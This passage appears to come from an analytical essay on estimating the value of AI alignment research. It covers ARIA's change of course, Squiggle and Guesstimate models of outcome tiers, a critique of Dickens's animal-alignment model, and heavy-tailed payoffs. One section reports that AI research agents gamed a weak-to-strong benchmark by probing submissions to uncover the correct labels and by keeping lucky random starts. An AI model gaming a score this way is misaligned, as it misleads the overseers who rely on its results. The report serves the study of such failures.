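The 2024 thesis already included resilience, as a benefit that would build up while AI ran critical systems safely, so Dalrymple could have estimated what it would be worth if rivals never cooperated. The move to cybersecurity was less predictable. None of the applications suggested in 2024 was about cybersecurity, and that year's call for proposals excluded verified software. The threat has grown since then, and ARIA's 2026 call cites an AI model that found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system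 known for its security.

### Re-planning or redefining success?

There is a strong case that cancelling the award was sensible re-planning. ARIA acted before it had spent the £18 million, explained why, and kept the original thesis online for comparison. Its forecast has also held up in one respect. By November 2026, general-purpose AI had written the proofs for the OSS-Fuzz libraries, and agents had proved security properties of Signal's code, without the team ARIA had planned to fund. These results support the decision only for proof-writing. The team would also have trained AI to help build world models and developed controllers that are easy to verify, and proofs about software are weak evidence that either will be developed without dedicated support.

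The case for redefinition rests on the new goals. Ammann's thesis does not report how far each of the original demonstrations had got, but it commits the programme to "regularly recalibrating what counts as the new ambitious frontier". That is reasonable when AI is improving quickly, but it also lets a programme adjust its goals to match what it has achieved. The objection that ended the old focus also applies to the new one, since AI companies are now verifying software themselves. ARIA can answer that it is pursuing harder targets than companies would choose, and that defenders need them sooner than anyone expected in 2024. That may well be right, but the call's criteria for projects are qualities such as the realism of the threat model and the credibility of the path to adoption, and it sets no level that would count as failure.

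Cancelling the award therefore looks like good management. But without probability estimates from 2024 and 2026, nobody can yet tell whether ARIA replaced a hard goal with an easier one or with one that is equally hard and more useful.

A dated record could have shown whether the change of course was re-planning or an excuse. For each tier, it would have needed a test of success, a deadline, a probability and a payoff, along with the outside events that would change them. An entry for Machine Learning might have read: "30% chance that general-purpose models can write these proofs by the end of 2025. If they can, cancel the award." Cancelling after that event would be re-planning, but cancelling without it, after the programme had missed its milestones, would look more like an excuse. ARIA would also have to keep scoring the abandoned goals at their original deadlines, so that changing course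 could not hide a failure.

ARIA's sprints provide part of such a record. Each blue team declares its specification and threat model, the red team reports every successful attack, and the teams must publish their specifications and proofs. However, the teams choose new targets every eight weeks with ARIA's approval, so a run of successes could be due to fast progress or easy targets. Applicants had to suggest harder follow-on targets, but ARIA did not ask for a fixed plan.

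Suppose a team had listed five targets at the start and given itself chances of 90%, 60%, 40%, 20% and 10% of reaching them by November 2027. It would expect to reach 2.2 of them. If it reached the first two and then swapped the other three for easier ones, it could report five successes out of five, even though it had reached only two of its original targets, about as many as it had forecast.

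## How are probabilities and values attached to tiers in Squiggle and Guesstimate?

Neither version of ARIA's thesis gives a probability or a value for its tiers. An estimator can supply them using Guesstimate or Squiggle, two tools for calculating with uncertain numbers. Both accept a range, such as "1 to 20", where an ordinary spreadsheet takes a single number.

### How the two tools work

Guesstimate, the older of the two tools, is a spreadsheet whose cells can hold probability distributions. In *Guesstimate*, Gooen (2015) announced it to the effective altruism community, where people often compared projects by expected value but rarely calculated how uncertain the answers were. The example in Guesstimate's *Introduction* estimates the number of piano tuners in Boston. Someone unsure how many pianos the city has can enter a range of 85,000 to 150,000, and every cell that depends on that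 number becomes uncertain too.

Squiggle is a small programming language for the same job. The nonprofit Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI) develops it and now also runs Guesstimate. Squiggle's *Introduction* recommends it for estimates based on intuition, not for data analysis, and says that non-programmers will usually find Guesstimate easier. Squiggle also cannot do Bayesian inference, so it cannot automatically revise probabilities in light of evidence. If agenda A's toy-model study succeeded, the estimator would have to work out the new probabilities by hand.

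Both tools can combine ranges by random sampling, also called the Monte Carlo method. Suppose one cell holds a range for the number of systems that a guarantee will cover and another holds a range for the value per system. The computer draws a random number from each range, multiplies the two, records the product and starts again. Guesstimate repeats this 5,000 times, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The 5,000 products show how likely each total value is.

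### Agenda A in Squiggle

The estimator first estimates how likely agenda A is to reach each higher tier of the ladder, given that it has reached the tier below. The probabilities that match the original ladder are 26%, 23% and 17%.

```
pTool = 0.26         // at least a useful tool
pGuarantee = 6 / 26  // given a tool: about 23%
pFull = 1 / 6        // given a guarantee: about 17%
```

The fractions keep the tiers' chances at exactly 20%, 5% and 1%. The rounded figures 0.23 and 0.17 would give a final mean of 17.0 units instead of 16.9.

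Next, the estimator gives each tier a 90% interval, a range they think has a 90% chance of containing the true value. Each interval must describe the payoff if the agenda ends in exactly that tier.

```
tool = 1 to 20
guarantee = 10 to 200
full = 300 to 3000
```

According to *Dist*, Squiggle's reference page for distributions, putting "to" between two numbers creates a lognormal distribution with a 5% chance of a value below the first number and a 5% chance of one above the second. A lognormal is a bell curve on a scale where each step multiplies the value instead of adding to it. The median of `1 to 20` is therefore about 4.5, because multiplying 1 by about 4.5 twice gives 20. A lognormal has only positive values, so a tier in which the research might do harm would need another distribution.

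The chained probabilities give the chance of getting at least as far as each tier. The estimator has to turn them into the chance of ending there:

```
endTool = pTool * (1 - pGuarantee)
endGuarantee = pTool * pGuarantee * (1 - pFull)
endFull = pTool * pGuarantee * pFull

agendaA = mixture(
  [0, tool, guarantee, full],
  [1 - pTool, endTool, endGuarantee, endFull]
)
```

A mixture is a distribution made by choosing between several others at random. For each sample, the computer picks a tier using the four weights, which must add up to 1, then draws a value from that tier's range. *time-to-botec*, a collection of code for comparing how programming languages handle sampling, uses a Squiggle program with the same structure, in which chained probabilities lead either to zero or to one of several ranges.

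Three more lines give the main results:

```
mean(agendaA)                          // about 16.9
cdf(agendaA, 0)                        // 0.74
endFull * mean(full) / mean(agendaA)   // about 0.72
```

The function `cdf` returns the probability that a value is at or below a given number, so agenda A has a 74% chance of being worth nothing. The last line shows that the full solution accounts for about 72% of the mean.

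| Tier | Chance | 90% interval | Median | Mean | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution | 1% | 300 to 3,000 | 949 | 1,212 | 12.1 |
| Limited guarantee | 5% | 10 to 200 | 45 | 67.7 | 3.4 |
| Useful tool | 20% | 1 to 20 | 4.5 | 6.8 | 1.4 |
| Nothing | 74% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Agenda A** | | | **0** | | **16.9** |

The original ladder gave 14 units because it valued the three tiers at 5, 60 and 1,000. The ranges have higher averages than these values because the long upper tail of a lognormal pulls its mean above its median. An estimator who still thinks a full solution is worth 1,000 units on average would have to enter a range of roughly 250 to 2,500.

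The distribution also gives the probability that an agenda will be worth its cost, which the mean alone does not. Agenda A costs 11 units and has an expected net gain of 5.9, but `1 - cdf(agendaA, 11)` is only about 0.09, so that probability is about 9%. This might matter a great deal to a funder with money for just one such project, and much less to a funder with a hundred unrelated ones.

### How far off can the sampled mean be?

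Squiggle draws 1,000 samples by default, of which only about ten will be full solutions. Full solutions supply most of the mean, so a run that happens to include six or fifteen can give a very different answer. The mean of `agendaA` will typically be off by about 5 units with 1,000 samples and by about 2 with 5,000. An estimator who ran the program once and got a mean of 10 units might reject an agenda that the same inputs justify funding.

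The remedy is to sample only the values and do the rest of the calculation exactly:

```
endTool * mean(tool) + endGuarantee * mean(guarantee) + endFull * mean(full)
```

This expression has the same true value as the mean of the mixture, but it uses all 1,000 samples of `full` to estimate the average value of a full solution, which reduces the typical error to about 0.3 units. Squiggle also has symbolic distributions, which store a formula instead of samples and so remove the error in the tier averages. The mixture is still useful for finding the chance of each outcome.

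### The same model in Guesstimate

Guesstimate's listed distributions don't include a mixture, but an estimator can build one from yes-or-no events. Guesstimate's *Distributions* lists a function, `bernoulli`, that returns 1 with a given probability and 0 otherwise.

| Cell | What it holds | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| AA | Does the agenda produce at least a tool? | `=bernoulli(0.26)` |
| AB | If so, at least a guarantee? | `=bernoulli(6/26)` |
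| AC | If so, a full solution? | `=bernoulli(1/6)` |
| AD | Value of a useful tool | `1 to 20` |
| AE | Value of a limited guarantee | `10 to 200` |
| AF | Value of a full solution | `300 to 3000` |
| AG | Value of agenda A | `=AA*((1-AB)*AD + AB*((1-AC)*AE + AC*AF))` |

Guesstimate assigns the letters automatically, so they may differ in a real sheet. If AA is 0, the last formula gives zero. If AA is 1 and AB is 0, it gives the value of a tool, and so on for the higher tiers.

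The estimator has to check which distribution each range uses. Guesstimate's *Input Types* offers three ways to interpret "300 to 3000": as a lognormal distribution, a normal one (the bell curve) or a uniform one, where every value in the range is equally likely and none lies outside it. The average of that range is 1,212 as a lognormal but 1,650 as either of the others. If all three value cells were normal, agenda A would be worth 23.9 units instead of 16.9, even though the ranges entered would be the same. The tool would also have an unintended 3% chance of a negative value.

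It is also easy to multiply each tier's value by its probability by accident, instead of simulating whether the tier occurs. The formula `=0.20*AD + 0.05*AE + 0.01*AF` has the right mean, but 90% of its samples fall between about 6 and 36 units, and none equal zero. That range shows how uncertain the expected value is, given doubts about what each tier is worth. The agenda itself will most likely produce nothing. The range of expected values and the range of outcomes are both useful, but a funder who mistook the first for the second would think a very risky project was quite safe.

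Guesstimate has another format, "26 of 100", which produces a range of probabilities centred on 26%. The range gets narrower as the numbers get larger, because 260 of 1,000 would be stronger evidence than 26 of 100. This format suits someone who has counted successes in past projects. People estimating alignment agendas seldom have such a record, so they have to guess how reliable their estimate is to choose between 100 and 1,000.

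### Which inputs move the result most?

One way to find out is to halve and double each input while keeping the others fixed. For a range, this means halving or doubling both ends.

| Input | Mean if halved | Mean if doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least a tool (26%) | 8.4 | 33.7 |
| Chance of a guarantee, given a tool (23%) | 9.3 | 32.0 |
| Chance of a full solution, given a guarantee (17%) | 11.1 | 28.3 |
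| Value of a full solution | 10.8 | 29.0 |
| Value of a limited guarantee | 15.2 | 20.2 |
| Value of a useful tool | 16.2 | 18.2 |

The first probability matters most because every tier above zero depends on it. Halving the first probability, the second probability or the value of a full solution brings the agenda's value below its cost of 11 units. The value of a tool hardly matters, even though its range is among the widest relative to its size. An estimator with limited time would do better to refine the three probabilities and the value of a full solution than the tool's range of "1 to 20".

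Changing all inputs equally is a crude test because some are more uncertain than others. Moving the value of a full solution across its 90% interval changes the mean from 7.7 to 34.7 units. Doing the same for the limited guarantee changes the mean only from 14.0 to 23.5.

Guesstimate's *Analysis Mode* describes a quicker check, which is to plot each input's samples against the output's. A strong upward pattern indicates an influential input. But the plots show only the effects of inputs that vary. In the sheet above, 0.26 is fixed, so the plots would show the difference between producing a tool and not producing one, but not what would happen if 0.26 were wrong.

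### Inputs that share a cause

The calculation assumes that each of the three probabilities is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. Suppose all three depend on whether the agenda's central theory is sound, which is as likely as not. If it is sound, each probability is 50% higher than the estimator's figure; if not, each is 50% lower.

The three averages are still 26%, 23% and 17%, and multiplying them still gives a 1% chance of a full solution. The correct chance is 1.75%, the average of 3.375% if the theory is sound and 0.125% if it is not. Agenda A's mean rises from 16.9 to 26.4 units, while its chance of being worth nothing stays at 74%.

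A Squiggle model can include the common cause as a variable that all three probabilities use:

```
theory = SampleSet.fromDist(mixture(0.5, 1.5))
pTool = 0.26 * theory
pGuarantee = (6 / 26) * theory
pFull = (1 / 6) * theory
afterTool = (1 - pFull) * mean(guarantee) + pFull * mean(full)
value = pTool * ((1 - pGuarantee) * mean(tool) + pGuarantee * afterTool)
mean(value)   // about 26
```

These lines replace the earlier definitions of the three probabilities. The first line turns the two possibilities into a list of samples. Squiggle combines such lists position by position, so a sample in which the theory is sound raises all three probabilities together. Guesstimate also makes cells vary together if they refer to the same third cell, but it has no simple way to set a correlation directly.

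An estimator can avoid the problem without extra code by estimating each step's probability for an agenda that has already succeeded at the previous step, rather than for an average agenda. An agenda that has produced a tool is more likely to have a sound theory, so in this example the chance of a guarantee given a tool is 29%, not 23%, and the chance of a full solution given a guarantee is 23%, not 17%. Multiplying 26%, 29% and 23% gives about 1.75% again.

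A shared cause can also lower the mean. Full solutions may be most likely in worlds where alignment turns out to be easy, but they might be worth less there because existing methods would have nearly sufficed. Suppose that in easy worlds the chance of a full solution is 1.5% and its average value is 606 units, while in hard worlds the figures are 0.5% and 1,818. If the two kinds of world are equally likely, the averages are still 1% and 1,212, but the top tier contributes 9.1 units instead of 12.1, which brings the value of the whole agenda to 13.8.

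Correlation between the values of different tiers makes no difference to the mixture, since the agenda can end in only one of them.

### Alignment in general and alignment to animals

*Cost-effectiveness model for AI alignment-to-animals vs. alignment-in-general* (Dickens, March 2026) presents a Squiggle model that compares spending on getting superintelligent AI to pursue any goal without killing everyone with spending on making sure that the goal includes animal welfare. The second kind of work has value only if somebody solves the first problem and the resulting AI would not have been good for animals anyway.

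| Input | Dickens's figure |
|---|---|
| Cost of solving alignment | $1 billion to $1 trillion, with a 75% chance that it exceeds $32 billion |
| Chance that researchers solve alignment | 12% |
| How many times cheaper alignment to animals is | 3 to 30 |
| Field-building multiplier, for the further spending that each dollar attracts | 1 to 10 for alignment to animals, none for alignment in general |
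| Chance that aligned AI is good for animals by default | 70% |
| Badness of the bad outcome for animals, relative to the goodness of the good one | 0.01 to 0.1 |

The 12% comes from a separate model, which also has a range for the total amount that people will invest in alignment. Researchers succeed in every sample where the investment exceeds the cost. Since the cost has a 75% chance of being above $32 billion, a smaller investment can succeed at most 25% of the time. If the cost is spread evenly over the lower half of the range on a logarithmic scale, a fixed investment of about $5 billion would give 12%.

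That calculation makes the assumptions about money explicit, but it adds little independent evidence. Dickens chose the cost range by judgement, then found that the resulting 12% chance roughly matched intuition, though Dickens would have guessed a bit higher, perhaps 20%. If the range has the assumed shape, raising the chance from 12% to 20% would take about $16 billion, or three times the investment.

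The main results follow closely from the averages of the inputs. For lognormal ranges, alignment to animals is 12.1 times cheaper on average, and its field-building multiplier averages 4.04. Its progress per dollar, relative to alignment in general, is then

12.1 × 4.04 × 0.12 × 0.30 ≈ 1.8

Dickens reports 1.7, with a 90% interval from 0.22 to 5.1, and notes that the figures change slightly from run to run. Rounding and sampling would account for the gap.

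Progress on one problem may be worth more than progress on the other, so Dickens also compares their effects on animals alone. Let the good outcome for animals be worth 1. The bad one averages about −0.04. Solving alignment is then worth 0.70 × 1 − 0.30 × 0.04 = 0.688 to animals, and solving alignment to animals as well would add the remaining 0.312. The comparison becomes

12.1 × 4.04 × 0.12 × 0.312 ÷ 0.688 ≈ 2.7

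which agrees with the published result (90% interval 0.34 to 7.9). The comparison leaves out all the benefits of alignment to humans, so it sets only a lower limit on the value of general alignment work.

Dickens calls the choice a close call and shows that a field-building multiplier of exactly 1 would reverse it, making general alignment work 1.5 times better for animals. Two inputs that each span a factor of ten, the relative cost and the multiplier, are enough to produce almost all of the wide interval around 2.7, so the interval includes hardly any uncertainty about the 12% or the 70%.

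### Where could tiers be added?

Dickens acknowledges that the model reduces outcomes for animals to "good" or "bad", when their values may span many orders of magnitude. One reason given for the 70% is that an aligned AI might reorganise the Earth to use its resources more efficiently, and wild animals would stop suffering because they would no longer exist. Dickens counts this as better than the present but not as the best possible result, yet in the model it has the same value as a future in which animals flourish. The good outcome could be divided into these two tiers.

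Suppose the 70% consists of a 35% chance that animals flourish, still worth 1, and a 35% chance that their suffering merely ends, worth 0.1. A further version could split off from the bad outcome a 1% chance that AI spreads animal suffering far beyond Earth, worth −10. The tier values and the split are invented, and the calculation assumes that alignment to animals would turn every other tier into flourishing.

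| Outcomes for animals if researchers solve alignment | Value of alignment to animals | Further gain available | Advantage of alignment to animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% good, 30% bad | 0.688 | 0.312 | 2.7 times |
| 35% flourishing, 35% suffering ends, 30% bad | 0.373 | 0.627 | 9.9 times |
| 35% flourishing, 35% suffering ends, 29% bad, 1% suffering spreads | 0.273 | 0.727 | 15.6 times |

Adding one tier to the good side changes the result almost as much as removing the field-building multiplier does, but in the opposite direction. With these invented numbers, the choice is no longer close. The binary version treats half of the "good" cases as if nothing remained to gain, so it leaves out much of the value of work on animals.

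The last row also shows why reporting the answer as a ratio is risky. Dickens says a future full of wild animal suffering could reasonably count as 100 times as bad as an ordinary good future is good. If the whole 30% had that value, solving alignment would be worth 0.7 − 30 = −29.3 to animals. General alignment work would then harm animals on average, and a ratio of benefits would make no sense, so the estimator would have to compare the two values per dollar directly.

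The estimator could also add a tier below the 12%. Dickens assumes that without a solution to alignment nobody can point AI at any goal, so work on animals is wasted in the other 88% of cases. But people might learn to control AI systems well enough to give them limited tasks, in which case some of the work on animals might still be useful. The estimator would need a probability for that case, the share of the benefit that survives, and a value for what general alignment research contributed to it.

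Misaligned AI is a third place where tiers could be used. The model gives it a value of zero for animals, although Dickens thinks it would most likely end wild animal suffering but might instead increase suffering enormously. If misaligned AI always ends suffering, and this is also worth 0.1 here, solving alignment gains animals 0.588 instead of 0.688. The advantage of alignment to animals then rises from 2.7 to 3.1.

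Spending is already graded in one respect, because Dickens gives each dollar proportional credit for solving a problem. For example, $1 million spent on a $10 billion problem counts as one ten-thousandth of the solution. Dickens would have preferred to model the chance that an extra dollar tips a problem from unsolved to solved, but this made the mathematics awkward. Proportional credit divides up the value of complete success, but it does not assign a value to a world in which research stops halfway.

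Adding tiers would not fix another problem Dickens acknowledges, which is that some inputs share a cause. Dickens thinks that today's main approaches to alignment will probably fail, and that they would probably be bad for animals if they succeeded. A solution would therefore be more likely to come from another approach, which helps explain why the 12% is low and the 70% is high. Someone more confident in current approaches might raise the 12% to 20%, which alone would increase the advantage from 2.7 to 4.4. But the same belief should also lower the 70%. If it fell to 50%, the advantage would be 10.6.

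### What Squiggle AI gets right and wrong

Dickens wrote an outline of the model in ordinary language and had Squiggle AI turn it into code, then corrected the draft and chose all the values. QURI released Squiggle AI because even experts often struggled with the programming and made mistakes in their models. A language model drafts the code from a description, and the system runs it and fixes any errors. It can then check suspicious results and add documentation.

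At its release, the system used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and usually took 20 seconds to 3 minutes. Gooen, its main user, reported that building a model took 10 to 30 minutes instead of 2 to 3 hours. The time saved is useful for an outcome ladder, because most of the code is routine and an estimator may want to test several sets of tiers.

The numbers deserve much less trust. QURI warns that the drafts are often highly overconfident and leave out important considerations, and that separate runs on the same question often give very different results. It recommends generating two to four versions and changing them heavily. One of its examples put the social benefit of smoking to a teenager at $500 to $2,000 a year, a range QURI calls overconfident. The announcement includes no quantitative measure of quality, partly because the true answers to such questions are seldom known.

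These warnings describe an old model. Longterm Wiki lists a later version that uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 and writes programs of up to 500 lines, and more recent models may well choose better ranges. But readers still couldn't tell from a better draft whether a figure is the estimator's considered view or one the estimator accepted because it looked reasonable.

Overconfidence would lower agenda A's mean as well as narrow its spread. If a draft valued the full solution at 700 to 1,300 units instead of 300 to 3,000, the median of that value would hardly change, but agenda A's mean would fall from 16.9 units to 14.4. An estimator who checked only the middle of the range would miss the difference.

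## When should the payoff be continuous or heavy-tailed instead of tiered?

Agenda A's Squiggle model has four tiers, three of which contain a range of values. An estimator could replace the tiers with one continuous payoff distribution, but that makes sense only if the payoff itself can take any value in a range. Many research estimates look smooth even though the payoff is all-or-nothing, because nobody knows how much work achieving it will take.

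### All-or-nothing problems of unknown difficulty

In an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt considers a problem with a fixed difficulty D. Spending less than D achieves nothing, and spending D solves the problem. If researchers knew D, their chance of success would jump from 0 to 1 when spending reached D. Because they do not know D, their chance of success rises gradually as spending passes more of the values D might have.

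Cotton-Barratt is interested in problems so unfamiliar that nobody can name even the order of magnitude of D. The suggested test is that no range from X to 10X has more than a 30% chance of containing it. Beliefs that vague form a wide, fairly flat curve on a logarithmic scale, so Cotton-Barratt treats the curve as exactly flat between the lowest plausible difficulty, x, and the highest, y. The chance of success by the time spending reaches z is then

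ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x)

Every doubling of total spending adds the same amount of probability. Economists would call these logarithmic returns.

Suppose that solving alignment would cost between $1 billion and $1 trillion, the range behind the 12% chance in Dickens's model, although Dickens put more weight on its upper half. Each doubling adds 10 percentage points. If spending has reached $10 billion, another $100 million adds

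ln(1.01) ÷ ln(1,000) ≈ 0.14 percentage points

This is the chance, judged before any work began, that the difficulty lies between $10 billion and $10.1 billion. A funder who has seen $10 billion spent without success can rule out every lower difficulty, which leaves only the range from $10 billion to $1 trillion. The next $100 million therefore has a ln(1.01) ÷ ln(100) ≈ 0.22% chance of solving the problem. If a full solution is worth 1,000 units, as on agenda A's original ladder, that money buys an expected 2.2 units.

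The chance falls to 0.04% after $100 billion has been spent without success, but rises to 0.11% after $900 billion. That rise is an artefact of assuming that $1 trillion is certain to be enough. Some problems can't be solved with any amount of money, and if the estimator starts with a 50% chance that alignment is one of them, the 0.22% becomes 0.09%.

Cotton-Barratt also gives a version with no upper limit, in which the next unit of spending succeeds with probability α/z. This version gives the same 0.22% if α is about 0.22. But most people would find it easier to guess the highest plausible cost than to guess α.

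Logarithmic returns break down when somebody knows more about the cost. If every solution needs $5 billion of routine testing, the first $4 billion cannot solve the problem. If a slow method would certainly work for $100 billion, the chance of success jumps at that point. (The $1 billion to $1 trillion range is itself a little too narrow for Cotton-Barratt's test, since each factor of ten has a 33% chance.)

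None of this requires a continuous payoff, because the result is worth either nothing or 1,000 units and spending changes only the probability of success. An estimator with an outcome ladder can apply the same formula to each threshold, using a lower range of costs for a useful tool than for a full solution.

### Fields with many problems

Cotton-Barratt argues in a second essay that a field made up of many separate problems can have smooth returns even in hindsight. If the problems' difficulties span several orders of magnitude and are mostly unrelated to their benefits, and researchers solve the easiest problems first, each doubling of total spending adds roughly the same benefit.

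Returns are still approximately logarithmic when researchers choose problems in other ways. In one of Cotton-Barratt's examples, a field has 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last, and researchers divide their effort equally among all the unsolved ones. An extra unit of spending is then about one-quarter as productive after 1,000 units as after 200, compared with one-fifth under exactly logarithmic returns.

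The argument also assumes that no single discovery is worth far more than the next best. Incremental work on known failures may meet this assumption, but an ambitious agenda usually doesn't, because its supporters hope for one result that matters more than everything before it. Cotton-Barratt suggests returning to the model of a single problem, or using a hybrid, in such cases.

### Payoffs that are a matter of degree

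A reduction in the training data needed to make a system safe is a clear example of a continuous payoff. When Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, about 2,400 examples were enough to come close to the released model's alignment score. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an earlier version of a paper by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), compares this with about 300,000 preference pairs for the open model Tülu 3 and over 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2-Chat. The test used 125 to 580 times less data, though it covered only ten failures and the model had already had some alignment training.

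If a developer would have done the safety training anyway, each dollar saved is worth about a dollar. Lower costs can matter much more when they change whether developers use a method. Suppose developers differ in how much they will pay for safety, with limits spread evenly from 0% to 50% of their training budgets. Cutting a method's cost from 40% of the budget to 20% raises the share of developers who use it from 20% to 60%. Because developers' limits vary, adoption across the industry rises continuously as the cost falls, even though each developer has a threshold.

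### Performance gap recovered

Researchers often report progress as a continuous score, and it is tempting to treat the score as the payoff. "Performance gap recovered" (PGR) is a good example. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced it at OpenAI to study how people might supervise AI that is more capable than they are. A weak model stands in for the human supervisor. It labels a set of examples, and a strong model trains on those labels, mistakes included. The researchers also train the strong model on correct labels to find its ceiling. Then

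PGR = (student − teacher) ÷ (ceiling − teacher)

A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as if every label had been correct.

Ordinary training recovered about 25% of the gap on language tasks with the smallest teachers and the largest student. Burns and colleagues raised this to nearly 80% by also rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, even when the teacher disagreed. Ordinary training recovered only about 10% when the task was predicting which ChatGPT replies people prefer, the task closest to real alignment training.

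By April 2026 the score was close to its maximum on a similar task with smaller models. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that two researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics but only 0.47 on code. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made performance worse on code. When the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The summary describes this as the most effective method, but Wen and colleagues, who give more detail, report that it had scored 0.78. They suspect that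 they drew out the model's knowledge badly and that a better attempt might succeed.

Some of the agents also raised the score without improving supervision. Because agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, some changed one uncertain answer at a time and checked whether the PGR rose, which revealed the correct label. Others kept whichever random starting point happened to score best. Anthropic disqualified the hacks it detected.

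Even an accurate PGR leaves out the size of the gap. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 90%, a PGR of 0.8 means 84% accuracy. If the ceiling is 62%, the same PGR means 61.6%. The score can also be positive on one dataset and negative on another. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) found that after weak-to-strong training on clean images, the student did worse than its teacher on 11 of 19 types of image corruption.

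The score and the payoff differ most for superhuman AI. Researchers can calculate a PGR only where they have correct answers, which they will not have for tasks beyond human ability. Burns and colleagues add that future models may imitate human errors more readily than today's strong models imitate the errors of weak models. Today's models are also trained on a great deal of text by capable humans, which may make their knowledge unusually easy to draw out.

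The August study of automated researchers has better evidence that its score tracks something useful, because results on separate behavioural audits improved as benchmark scores rose. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect benchmark score, with the least progress on sycophancy and the most on reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success). Chen and colleagues still describe both the benchmarks and the audits as proxies for how a model would behave in use. They also found that larger training sets did not bring higher scores, so the amount of work put in is a poor guide to the score, let alone the value.

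### Converting a score into value

An estimator has to choose a curve that links the score to the payoff. Let s be the score and let a perfect result be worth about 100 units. Three possible links are

- **Linear:** v = 100s
- **S-shaped:** v = 100 ÷ (1 + e^(−20(s − 0.8)))
- **Threshold:** v = 100 if s is at least 0.95, and 0 otherwise

The table applies them to four of the PGRs above. The values are invented.

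| PGR | Linear | S-shaped | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 (human researchers) | 23 | about 0 | 0 |
| 0.47 (best method, on code) | 47 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.78 (method tried in production) | 78 | 40 | 0 |
| 0.97 (best method, on chat) | 97 | 97 | 100 |

All three links give the best result nearly the same value, but they disagree completely about the 0.78.

A linear link suits separate, recoverable harms, since halving the number of sycophantic replies roughly halves the damage. A threshold is more plausible when an attacker can keep trying. Suppose training cuts the success rate of a jailbreak from 10% to 2%, which closes 80% of the gap. Someone who makes 100 independent attempts still has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Cutting that chance to 10% would require closing 99% of the gap.

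The S-shaped link also suits an estimator who believes there is a threshold, most likely near 0.8, but is unsure exactly where.

An average score is enough to calculate the expected payoff only if the link is linear. Suppose one agenda is sure to score 0.6 and another is equally likely to score 0.2 or 1. Both average 0.6, and under the linear link both are worth 60 units. Under the threshold link they are worth 0 and 50, and under the S-shaped link about 2 and 49. The estimator therefore has to convert each possible score into value before averaging.

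### How a wide range raises the mean

Once the payoff is in units of value, the shape of its distribution can matter more than its middle. For a lognormal with a 90% interval from a to b, where σ is the standard deviation of the payoff's logarithm,

median = √(ab)

σ = ln(b/a) ÷ 3.29

mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

The 3.29 is the number of standard deviations that the middle 90% of a bell curve spans.

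| 90% interval | Median | σ | Mean | Share of mean from the top 10% of outcomes | Share from the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 10 | 1.4 | 27 | 55% | 18% |
| 1 to 1,000 | 32 | 2.1 | 287 | 79% | 41% |
| 1 to 10,000 | 100 | 2.8 | about 5,000 | 94% | 68% |

Raising the upper end from 100 to 1,000 roughly triples the median but multiplies the mean by 11. An estimator who pictures a typical success would estimate about 32 units for the second row and undervalue the agenda by a factor of nine.

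It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and let the formula supply payoffs that dominate the answer. In the second row, about two-thirds of the mean comes from payoffs above 1,000, which lie outside the interval the estimator entered. The estimator may never have thought about what such an outcome would involve.

### Pareto tails

A Pareto distribution has an even heavier tail. If m is the smallest possible payoff, the chance of exceeding any larger value x is

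P(X > x) = (m/x)^α

where α, the tail index, is smaller for heavier tails. The mean is the integral of P(X > x) from zero upwards, as in the continuous version of the outcome ladder. It comes to

mean = αm ÷ (α − 1), if α is greater than 1

If α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite. With α = 1 and m = 1, payoffs between 1 and 2 contribute about 0.69 to the mean, those between 2 and 4 contribute another 0.69, and so does every later doubling, so the sum grows without limit. With α = 0.7, each doubling contributes 23% more than the one before. With α = 2, each contributes half as much as the one before, and the mean is 2.

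The mean is also very sensitive to α when α is slightly above 1. For m = 1, the mean is 11 if α is 1.1 and 101 if α is 1.01. Hardly anyone could use intuition to justify choosing one of these exponents over the other.

### Why a ceiling matters

Real payoffs have a maximum. In Christiano's example for ARC, the risk of an AI takeover starts at 20% and ARC's work lowers it by 0.4 percentage points on average. No result could lower it by more than 20 points, so the best possible outcome is worth 50 times the average. Valuing humanity's survival more highly does not change that ratio, because it multiplies every outcome by the same number.

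An estimator can include the limit by counting any payoff above a ceiling M as M. The mean is then the integral of P(X > x) from zero to M, which is always finite.

| Distribution | Mean with no ceiling | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, 1 to 100 | 27 | 27 | 26 |
| Lognormal, 1 to 1,000 | 287 | 243 | 143 |
| Pareto, m = 1, α = 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Pareto, m = 1, α = 0.7 | Infinite | 50 | 24 |

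For the heaviest tail, the ceiling makes an infinite mean finite, but the new mean depends on the ceiling chosen. Raising the ceiling to a million would increase the mean to 208. The ceiling is still an improvement, because people can debate the most an agenda could achieve, while an infinite value would make the agenda better than every alternative, however small its chance of success.

A ceiling would make little difference to the estimate for Agenda A. If no full solution could be worth more than 3,000 units, the agenda's mean would fall only from 16.9 to 16.3, because its range of values for a full solution is fairly narrow.

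### Why samples miss the tail

The sampling error that affects agenda A's mean gets worse as the tail gets heavier. For a lognormal, the standard error of the average of n samples, as a share of the true mean, is

√(e^(σ²) − 1) ÷ √n

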